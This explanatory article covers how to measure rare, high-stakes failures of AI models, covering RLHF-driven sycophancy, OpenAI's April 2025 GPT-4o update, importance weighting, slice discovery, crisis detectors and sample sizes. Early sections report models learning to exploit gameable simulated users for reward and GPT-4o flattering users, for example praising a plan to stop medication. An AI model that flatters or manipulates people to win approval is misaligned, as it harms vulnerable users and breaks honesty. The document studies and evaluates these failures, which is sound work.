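In two controlled experiments with 1,604 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people also rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how such preferences affect a model trained on human feedback. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training makes the model agree more or less depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's view and the learned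 reward, measured on the model before training. If the answers that agree with the user already score higher on average than the model's other answers, training makes agreement more common.

Whether a model learns to exploit users also depends on the training method and the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings, made half of the users gameable, and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in the advice (+0.81) and political (+0.72) settings. When the researchers cast the advice chatbot as a therapist and removed clues in users' writing style, the results moved towards those in the therapy setting. Larger models seem better both at heeding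 an explicit reason for caution and at picking up subtle signs that a user wants approval.

The newer study's training method compared several answers to the same prompt, so a model could only learn harmful behaviour that it already produced fairly often. According to that study, the earlier one drew 160 conversations in each round and kept the ten best and ten worst. Gameable users, at two per cent of traffic, would account for about three of the 160. If all three conversations rated near the top, these users would supply three of the ten positive examples, fifteen times their share of traffic. Safety training gave more protection under the newer method, but not reliably. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in exploitation for the first half of training and then overtook the two smallest models. Most safety benchmarks again failed to predict the harm. These results also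 come from simulated users and fairly small models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a related problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) gives an example that a user posted on Reddit. The user told ChatGPT about a plan to stop taking medication, and its reply began, "I am so proud of you".

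The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs signal.

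OpenAI checked the model in four ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, users seemed to like the new model. Such tests measured aggregates of thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Safety evaluations included questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users, and none tracked sycophancy. Expert testers also talked to the model. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off.

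OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back the update despite favourable metrics. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI monitored feedback and early use, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

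In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. OpenAI also said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

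OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic, and managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. If that is right, the company had a specific warning about sycophancy before it approved the model.

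The incident shows that good aggregate metrics can accompany a serious fault in behaviour. It is weaker evidence that harm fell on a particular group, since OpenAI published no failure rates for medical questions, people in crisis or any other category, before or after the update. Many users also noticed the fault within days, which might not have happened if it had affected only 0.5% of conversations. The *New York Times* identified nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died, but those cases do not measure the update's effect. The Star's reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), dates the first worrying emails from users to March, before the update came out. The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

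### Estimating reward from too few logged cases

A developer may want to estimate a new version's reward before any user sees it. One common method reweights records of the old version's answers. For each logged request xᵢ, the developer knows which answer aᵢ the old version gave, what reward rᵢ it earned, and how likely each version was to give that answer. The estimate of the new version's average reward is

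V = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ) ÷ n, where mᵢ = P_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) ÷ P_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The multiplier mᵢ, or importance weight, corrects for how often the old version gave each answer. If the new version would give an answer ten times as often, each logged case with that answer counts ten times. The estimate is right on average as long as the old version sometimes gave every answer the new one might give, but a single estimate can still be far off.

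Suppose a log of 10,000 requests includes 50 high-stakes questions about medicines. The old version referred people to a pharmacist 98% of the time and answered directly 2% of the time, while the new version always answers directly and is right in 96% of cases. The referrals get a multiplier of 0, because the new version would never make them, and each direct answer gets a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. With 50 medicine questions, each correct direct answer in the log therefore adds 100 percentage points to the new version's estimated success rate. The estimate is 0% if the log contains no correct direct answers (a probability of about 38%), 100% if it contains one (about 37%), and an impossible 200% if it contains two (about 18%). The rest of the time, it is 300% or more.

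The developer could estimate the failure rate in the same way, but about 96% of such logs would contain no failed direct answer. The new version would then seem never to fail on the slice, though its true failure rate is 4%. A log of all million requests in a day would help, since it would contain about 100 direct answers to high-stakes questions. Even so, roughly one in four of these larger logs would give an estimated failure rate of 2% or lower, no worse than the old version's.

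The overall estimate would give little warning. Even if the developer knew the reward on ordinary requests exactly, a slice estimate of 0%, 100% or 200% would put overall success at 95.5%, 96.0% or 96.5%, all above the old version's 95.0%.

A common variant divides by the sum of the multipliers instead of n. The resulting estimate can't exceed 100%, but in this example it is just the success rate among the logged direct answers. If the log has only one such answer, the estimate is either 0% or 100%, and if it has none, there is no estimate.

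Developers can avoid large multipliers by using a reward model instead, as Han and colleagues did. They scored answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores of ten model versions with the change in hearts when those versions went live. The correlation was 0.95, so the scores predicted the overall result well. But at the prevalence in the running example, only 50 of the 10,000 prompts would be high-stakes, and errors on those would barely affect the correlation. Han and colleagues recommend checking helpfulness, accuracy and safety separately before release.

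### Choosing the best of many candidates

Choosing among many versions makes estimation errors more harmful, because the highest score is probably due partly to luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidates, each on its own random sample of 10,000 requests, and all 20 are right 95% of the time. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will average about 95.4%. The developer will think the winner is an improvement when it is no better than the others.

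The effect is larger when the slice is small. If each candidate has a true failure rate of 4% on high-stakes questions, it has a 13% chance of answering all 50 in a test correctly. With 20 candidates, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 94%. A developer who chose a candidate for its perfect score would still release a version that fails on 4% of high-stakes questions. The same error can affect audits that compare many routers.

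Testing the highest-scoring version on new requests removes the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the reward is wrong. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version from the training round with the highest reward, as they expected a developer would. In their settings, a high reward often came from exploiting users, and that behaviour would have scored well again on a new sample of the same feedback. Han and colleagues also selected on a smaller scale, generating four answers at a time during training and learning from the best-scoring one. This favours any answer that the reward model overrates, such as one with an unnecessary goodbye.

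### Penalising harm to individuals

Instead of changing how developers choose among versions, Li and colleagues change the reward itself, using the harm penalty from their example of the four patients. For patients in state x, the harm rate of treatment a relative to a reference treatment a′ is

harm rate = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x)

Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment a. The comparison is *counterfactual* because a patient receives only one of the two treatments at a time, so nobody sees the outcome under the other.

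Their method first uses past records to estimate the mean and spread of outcomes under each treatment, calculates the harm rate from these estimates, and subtracts a penalty proportional to that rate from each recorded outcome. It then applies fitted Q-iteration to the adjusted outcomes. This standard learning procedure repeatedly estimates the long-term value of each treatment in each state, and the final policy chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value. Li and colleagues also show that the policy chosen with a given penalty gives the best outcomes possible under a corresponding limit on total harm.

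The test of the method used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four drug combinations. A policy that ignored harm had an estimated harm rate of 0.268 and an average outcome of 6.063. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 0.065 and 0.130, depending on the settings, and the average outcome was 6% to 19% lower. The treatment choices in the original records did worse than either on both measures, with a harm rate of 0.383 and an average outcome of 3.345.

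These figures depend on assumptions that the records cannot confirm. One is that no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of treatment and what happens next. If doctors gave a stronger drug to patients who looked frail and did not record the frailty, the drug would appear more harmful than it is. Another concerns how closely a patient's outcomes under the two treatments would be correlated. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the harm rate is

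Φ((mean under a′ − mean under a) ÷ s), where s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose treatment a is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 1. It harms 24% of patients if ρ is 0 and 16% if ρ is 0.5, and the share falls to zero as ρ approaches 1. Patient records can't determine ρ, because no patient's record contains both outcomes. Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of values for ρ, as they did with the HIV data.

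Li and colleagues measure the penalty's success with the same estimated harm rates that the penalty uses, so an error in those estimates would affect both the penalty and the measure of its success. Their evaluation also relies on importance weighting, which becomes unstable when few records match the new policy. And a harm rate counts a slightly worse outcome the same as a disastrous one. They offer a second version of the method that uses the expected size of the loss, which is closer to expected harm.

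The operator of an assistant can avoid part of this problem by running both versions on the same requests and comparing their answers. In the running example, if the new version's 200 daily high-stakes failures include all 100 of the old version's, 100 people a day get a wrong answer where the old version would have given a right one. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, 200 people do. The comparison could show which case is closer to the truth, provided someone can tell which answers are wrong.

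## How high-stakes slices are defined and found

The calculations so far assume that the operator knows which requests are high-stakes. In practice, the operator has to identify them, either by listing in advance the kinds of request where a mistake would do serious harm, or by collecting the system's mistakes and looking for groups of requests where they are unusually common. The two methods find different slices. In either case, software then has to recognise the slice in live traffic, and it misclassifies some requests.

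### Slices fixed in advance

A slice can be defined in advance by the request's topic, such as doses of medicine, by the user's state, such as acute distress, or by whether the assistant is about to do something irreversible, such as sending a payment. Irreversible actions are often the easiest to recognise, because the operator can check which tool the assistant is calling without interpreting anyone's words. Identifying high-stakes coding tasks may also require predicting how much damage an error would do.

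OpenAI defines several slices of ChatGPT's traffic by the user's mental state. It maps the possible harms, writes guides that describe the signs of each harm and good and bad answers, and asks clinicians to review the definitions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05%, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03%. At a million messages a day, that would be about 100, 500 and 300 messages.

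An operator can define slices by topic before the system makes any mistakes, though these slices cover only the harms people thought of. OpenAI had long tested new models on suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, six months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A list of topics can also hide a fault that affects several of them. An assistant that read "1,5" as 15 would get some drug doses and some bank transfers wrong by a factor of ten, and neither a medical slice nor a financial one would reveal the common cause.

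### Searching for clusters of errors

Searching through a system's errors can reveal groups that nobody had listed. In medical imaging, this work goes back to Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They used "hidden stratification" to mean that a category such as "lung cancer" contains distinct, unlabelled subgroups. They tried three techniques and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

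In *schema completion*, an expert writes a fuller list of subgroups and uses it to label the test data. A model trained on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The researchers also used subgroup labels for MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays originally labelled only as "normal" or "abnormal", to compare AUC, the chance that a model gives a random abnormal image a higher score than a random normal one. AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images showing surgical hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Schema completion is slow, and it misses any subgroup that the expert leaves off the list.

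*Error auditing* starts from the model's mistakes instead. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on CXR14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Many of the collapsed lungs that the model missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, but the overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the cases in the test set had a drain. The model therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose condition was life-threatening. An audit like this relies on someone noticing the pattern, which is harder when the subgroup is rare.

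In *algorithmic measurement*, software looks for the subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts images into a chosen number of groups with similar features, and compared a group with many errors to one with few. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error group, a difference that would have given an auditor a strong hint. Clustering can only separate subgroups that the chosen features already distinguish, and it failed on MURA, where surgical hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%.

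### Finding subgroups when labels are missing

Hospitals often record too little about patients and equipment for a full schema, so recent work has focused on automatic methods. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise enlarged hearts, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then clustered the images by the model's scores and by features from CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text. They fitted the clusters on about 22,000 images and tested them on another 22,000.

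This produced 15 subgroups of 223 to 4,354 test images each. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these subgroups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and diagnosis. Eleven of the 15 differed significantly from the remaining images after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The records explained some of the subgroups, such as one that contained many patients with pacemakers. But in two subgroups with similar descriptions, the share of enlarged hearts that the model found differed by 24 percentage points, and nothing in the records explained the difference. Experts would have to examine such images themselves. The choice of features also affects which subgroups are found. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical material, the accuracy gaps were similar, but the subgroups were different and more of them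 involved lung disease.

*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method for grouping images that come without metadata. CAPRA estimates attributes like age band or image quality from each image, corrects the estimated probabilities on a small labelled set, and groups the images by the result. The researchers compared it with ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a model's decision. They checked how often each method's groups matched the recorded attribute most closely tied to errors. CAPRA's groups matched 83.3% of the time on photographs of the retina and 81.7% on skin lesions, compared with 37.4% and 27.8% for ExMap. On chest X-rays, ExMap matched more often, at 84.2% compared with 70.5% for CAPRA.

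The attribute with the largest gap was age for retinas and the lesion's location on the body for skin, so a list of weak slices from one application may not help in another. CAPRA also searches only along attributes that someone has chosen, so it shares part of the weakness of slices fixed in advance.

Clustering by a neural network's features may miss some failures, because training teaches networks to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to the task. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that some of those differences cause the errors, so they grouped X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail instead. In one test, on fluid around the lungs, AUC was between 0.82 and 0.87 when they split patients by age, sex or camera view, but only 0.645 in the slice that their method isolated. That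 slice pools images that fit none of the larger clusters, so its low AUC is a sign that unusual images are risky but doesn't identify what is wrong with them.

Language models also make clustered errors. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters that recognise typical mistakes in generated text. For one model writing MLIR, a code format used in compilers, three of the 20 filters caught 51.7% of the errors. All 20 caught about 74%, so roughly a quarter matched none of them. Other slices are hard to recognise because their members share no vocabulary. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had software choose which online comments a person should label. A few hundred labels were enough to learn slices about women or Christians with high accuracy. In the same set-up, accuracy hardly improved with fewer than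 1,000 labels on slices defined by readers' reactions, such as disagreement. Questions about medicines may share drug names, but people can express distress in almost any words.

### Common errors and costly errors

None of these methods measures harm. In the 2019 study, AUC was 0.15 below the overall figure for degenerative joint disease and 0.10 below it for collapsed lungs without a drain. A search that ranked subgroups by the size of the gap would put degenerative disease first, even though the patients with collapsed lungs could die without treatment. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered the gap for degenerative disease unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding and seldom leads to rapid complications.

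Even within a subgroup, the number of errors can be a poor guide to the harm they cause. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, the model was least accurate in a subgroup where it called nearly every heart enlarged. In another subgroup, associated with men of high body mass, its accuracy was 89%, slightly above average, because most of the hearts were normal. But it found only about 10% of the enlarged ones. If a missed diagnosis is much worse than a false alarm, the second subgroup is more worrying.

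The usual tests of slice discovery don't measure how serious an error is. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, scores methods partly by how many of the ten most typical examples in a discovered slice belong to a known error slice. Clustering can also discard severe failures that happen only once or twice. *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a language model's failures into described types with a clustering algorithm that marks isolated cases as noise.

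In the running example, the new version fails on 4% of requests in each slice, so a search for clusters of errors would not separate the two. Under the old version, the high-stakes slice would look like a strength. An operator could discover that its failure rate had doubled only by defining the slice from knowledge of harm, or by clustering the requests on which the two versions differ. Searching for errors is therefore a useful supplement to a list of harms, but someone still has to judge how much harm failures in each discovered group could cause.

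### Assigning live requests to a slice

Once the operator has defined a slice, a *detector* has to recognise the requests that belong to it as they arrive. The detector is usually a model that scores each request and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports an early use in ChatGPT, where OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model.

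Two numbers describe how well a detector works. *Recall* is the share of high-stakes requests that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged requests that really are high-stakes. Suppose the detector in the running example has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. A day's traffic then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 4,750 | 250 |
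| Ordinary requests | 9,950 | 985,050 |

Only about 32% of the 14,700 flags are right, and the detector misses 250 high-stakes requests a day. Its accuracy is nearly 99.0%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.5%.

Low precision is hard to avoid when a slice is rare, and a balanced test set hides it. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a detector made by their company, Verily, on 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 other messages. It caught 99.0% of the crisis messages and correctly passed 99.2% of the rest, so more than 99% of its flags were correct. The researchers calculated that precision would fall to about 72% if only 2% of messages came from people in crisis. At the running example's prevalence of 0.5%, it would be about 38%.

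False flags also distort the slice's failure rate. Suppose the operator judges the two versions on all flagged requests, and wrongly flagged requests fail as often as other ordinary ones. The old version fails on 2% of the 4,750 high-stakes requests and 5% of the 9,950 ordinary ones, or 4.03% of the total. The new version fails on 4% of both kinds, and so on 4.0% of the total. The slice's measured failure rate would fall slightly even though failures on high-stakes requests had doubled. To avoid this, somebody has to check a sample of the flags and remove the ordinary requests before calculating the rate.

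Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall. A stricter detector with 80% recall that wrongly flags 0.2% of ordinary requests would miss 1,000 high-stakes requests a day instead of 250, but about 67% of its flags would be correct. Which detector is better depends on what happens to flagged requests. If they only go to a stronger model, each false flag uses a little extra computing. If they go to a human reviewer, thousands of false flags are unaffordable.

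Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Beyond Simulations*, when they checked 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work for Ash's maker. They ran a language model four times on each conversation to look for suicide risk or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed possible cases that Ash's own detector had missed. For the first 10,000 conversations, one positive result was enough to send a case for review. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so the researchers required three positive results out of four for the rest.

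### Which requests a detector misses

If the 250 missed requests were a random sample of the slice, the new version would fail on about ten of them. But detectors tend to miss unusual or indirect requests, which the assistant may also misunderstand. If it failed on 20% of the missed requests, 50 of the 200 daily high-stakes failures would go uncounted, and the failure rate on the requests the detector caught would be 3.2% instead of 4%.

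Tests built from obvious examples can hide a detector's failures. About 91% of the crisis messages in the study by Nelson and colleagues stated the danger explicitly, but real users may be less direct. One user of the Ash chatbot had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how urgent the risk was. When the user later wrote only in code, the detector did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them using the earlier explanation and offered crisis resources.

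A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, found that its crisis banner was unreliable in the most dangerous cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in 32 variants. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 runs where the person had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 where the person had not. A senior author calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

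That description overstates the results, because all 16 banners in the first group came from one scenario and all 23 in the second came from another. The results do show that the banner was erratic. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 runs that included them.

The service's medical advice had a similar weakness. In 128 runs on four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it never understated the urgency. But in 64 runs on two emergencies where the danger lay in how the illness was developing, it understated the urgency 33 times, 28 of them for a worsening asthma attack. A detector that also relied on obvious textbook signs would miss the patients who got the worst advice.

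Detectors and assistants don't always fail together. Psychologists confirmed 80 conversations involving suicide risk or self-harm that Ash's detector had missed, and in 77 of them the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. That is good evidence for having two independent systems, but the chatbot, the detector and the checking model could still have all missed some conversations. To look for those, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six showed signs of risk, and the chatbot had responded properly in all six, but six cases are too few to rule out a rare kind of miss.

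### How large a slice should be

A broad slice can hide a dangerous failure, as in the earlier case of doses for infants. Suppose questions about infants' doses make up 100 of the 5,000 daily high-stakes requests, and a version fails on 20% of them and 2% of the other 4,900. It would fail on 118 requests, or 2.36% of the slice, and would pass a limit of 2.5%. The operator would see the problem only by tracking infants' doses separately.

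Narrow slices have too few cases to judge. If the operator divided the 5,000 requests into 100 equal slices, each would have 50 a day. With a true failure rate of 2% everywhere, about eight of the 100 would still show three or more failures on any given day, an apparent rate of at least 6%. Staff would spend their time investigating differences that were due to chance. Combining attributes shrinks the slices quickly. Ten topics, five age bands and twenty languages give 1,000 combinations, with an average of five high-stakes requests a day in each. CAPRA avoids this by examining one attribute at a time, and it ignores groups below a minimum size.

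Narrow slices are also harder to detect. With the same 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate, a detector for the 100 questions about infants' doses would correctly flag 95 of them but wrongly flag about 10,000 other questions, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags would be right.

Small groups are also a problem for slice discovery. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered only clusters of more than 100 images, and Halimi and colleagues merged all clusters of fewer than ten. Such minimums reduce noise, but they also exclude small groups in which failures might be severe. An operator can reasonably set a lower minimum for a group that experts consider dangerous. For example, an operator can probably combine questions about two common painkillers for adults into one slice, but should keep questions about infants' doses separate because errors there are especially harmful.

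### Slices that depend on a whole conversation

Sometimes a request can be placed in a high-stakes slice only by reading the earlier conversation. A question about the usual dose of a painkiller looks routine on its own, but the stakes are high if the user mentioned severe kidney disease twenty messages earlier. A detector that reads one message at a time will miss that risk, and tests made of single messages, like the one by Nelson and colleagues, can't measure how often this happens.

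The warning signs may be spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short model-written notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can consult later. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its internal tests of risk that emerged across conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after, so readers can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an error in one could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as dangerous or overlook a real warning.

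The operator also has to decide whether to count messages, conversations or users. OpenAI's figure for suicidal thoughts or intent is 0.05% of messages, but 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs in a given week. Counting every message in a flagged conversation as high-stakes adds thank-yous and small talk to the slice, and good answers to those can hide a bad answer to the one message that mattered. Counting only the alarming message leaves out the innocent-looking question that followed it.

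A conversation can also become high-stakes after the assistant has answered some of the messages. Suppose someone asks for the maximum dose of a drug and says three messages later that life feels pointless. A detector can send the rest of the conversation to a stronger model, but only a later review can add the first answer to the high-stakes slice.

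## Measuring failure rates when cases are rare

Once the operator can recognise high-stakes requests, it still has to measure how often the assistant fails on them. Randomly sampling traffic is an inefficient way to do this because so few requests are high-stakes. In the running example, 1,000 random requests include about five high-stakes ones, and the old version fails on a high-stakes request in only one of every 10,000 requests overall.

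### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester grades n high-stakes answers and finds no failures. The true failure rate p may still be above zero, because a version that fails now and then can get through n cases by luck. If the cases are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

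(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. No failures in 300 cases means that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample has to include about 600,000 requests to contain 3,000 from the slice.

The test is also hard to pass. A version that fails on 0.05% of cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. If the tester finds one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 4,700 cases. Ten messages from the same conversation provide less evidence than ten from different conversations, because they tend to succeed or fail together.

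### Telling two versions apart

To compare two versions with failure rates h₁ and h₂, a tester needs roughly this many cases for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] ÷ (h₂ − h₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 sets the test's *power*, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. For the failure rates of 2% and 4% in the running example, n is about 1,140. The tester would expect about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one. A random sample would need about 228,000 requests per version to include that many high-stakes cases.

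About 6,900 requests per version are enough to confirm that the average improved. A sample of that size contains about 35 high-stakes requests, on which the old version would fail 0.7 times on average and the new one 1.4 times. In nearly half of such tests, the new version would show no more high-stakes failures than the old one. An operator who plans the test around the average therefore gets good evidence of the improvement but almost no evidence about whether high-stakes failures became more common.

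Rarer failures require larger samples. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% takes about 11,700 cases per version. Small margins also require large samples. To show with 80% power that the old version, whose true failure rate is 2%, meets a limit of 2.5%, the operator needs about 5,600 cases, which is more than a day's high-stakes traffic.

Running both versions on the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. If the new version fails wherever the old one does and also on another 2% of requests, about 400 requests are enough, because the tester needs to find only six on which the new version alone fails. If the two versions fail on entirely different requests, testing them on the same ones does not reduce the number.

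### Oversampling and reweighting

A tester can find slice cases by grading fewer requests if they use *oversampling*, which means drawing more cases from a slice than its share of traffic would supply. The detector in the earlier example flags 14,700 requests a day, and about 32% of those are high-stakes. Grading about 3,500 flagged requests would provide the same 1,140 high-stakes cases as grading 228,000 random requests.

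The results then need *reweighting* before they describe real traffic. If a group contains N requests and the tester samples n of them, each sampled request stands for N ÷ n. With k₁ high-stakes failures in the flagged sample and k₂ in the unflagged one, the estimated daily total is

F = k₁ × (N₁ ÷ n₁) + k₂ × (N₂ ÷ n₂)

Suppose the tester samples 3,500 of the 14,700 flagged requests and 10,000 of the 985,300 unflagged ones. Each flagged request then stands for 4.2 requests and each unflagged one for about 99. The new version fails on about 45 high-stakes requests in the flagged sample, which represent 190 failures a day. Another ten failures a day occur among the high-stakes requests that the detector misses, so the true total is 200. In about nine tests out of ten, the unflagged sample contains none of those ten failures, and the estimate is 190. In most of the others, it contains one, which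 raises the estimate to about 290.

Finding no failures in a sample of 10,000 unflagged requests isn't very reassuring either. By the rule of three, the failure rate among unflagged requests could still be as high as 0.03%, or about 296 undetected failures a day. To narrow that range, the tester would have to grade far more unflagged requests or use a second detector that misses different failures.

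### Scores on hard cases

Reweighting requires knowing how likely each case was to enter the sample. Developers often can't know this for hard test sets, because they choose or write the cases to provoke failures.

Suppose 100 of the 5,000 daily high-stakes requests are hard, and the old version fails on 50 of them and on 50 of the other 4,900. A test of only hard cases would show a 50% failure rate, while the rate across all 5,000 requests is 2%. An update that fixed half of the hard failures would halve the test's failure rate to 25%, but would cut the overall rate by only a quarter, to 1.5%. If the update also caused 50 new failures on the easier requests, the overall rate would instead rise to 2.5%, but the test would still show a drop to 25%.

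Hard cases are still valuable for finding faults and for comparing how well different versions handle such cases. About 55 cases per version are enough to tell a 50% failure rate from a 25% one, but even a precise score on a hard test doesn't measure how often a system fails in use.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations in ChatGPT gives estimates from live traffic and scores on hard cases. It covers an update to GPT-5, which was then the default model. The live estimates and automated scores compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

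| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in undesired answers, live traffic | Fall on hard cases, judged by clinicians | Compliant answers on hard cases, judged automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

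On the hard psychosis and mania cases, undesired answers fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction, compared with a 65% reduction in live traffic. On the suicide and self-harm cases, they fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction, which is close to the estimated reduction in live traffic. Gains on hard cases can therefore overstate gains in live use, by an amount that varies. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, because it selected cases that were likely to produce bad answers and made the tests hard enough that models would not score close to 100%.

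For live traffic, the report gives the percentage fall in undesired answers but not the rates themselves. A fall of 65% could mean a drop from 2% to 0.7% or from 20% to 7%, so outsiders can't calculate expected harm from it.

OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce an apparent prevalence of 0.01% even if nobody had the symptoms. That equals OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. The company expects its estimates to change as its definitions and methods improve.

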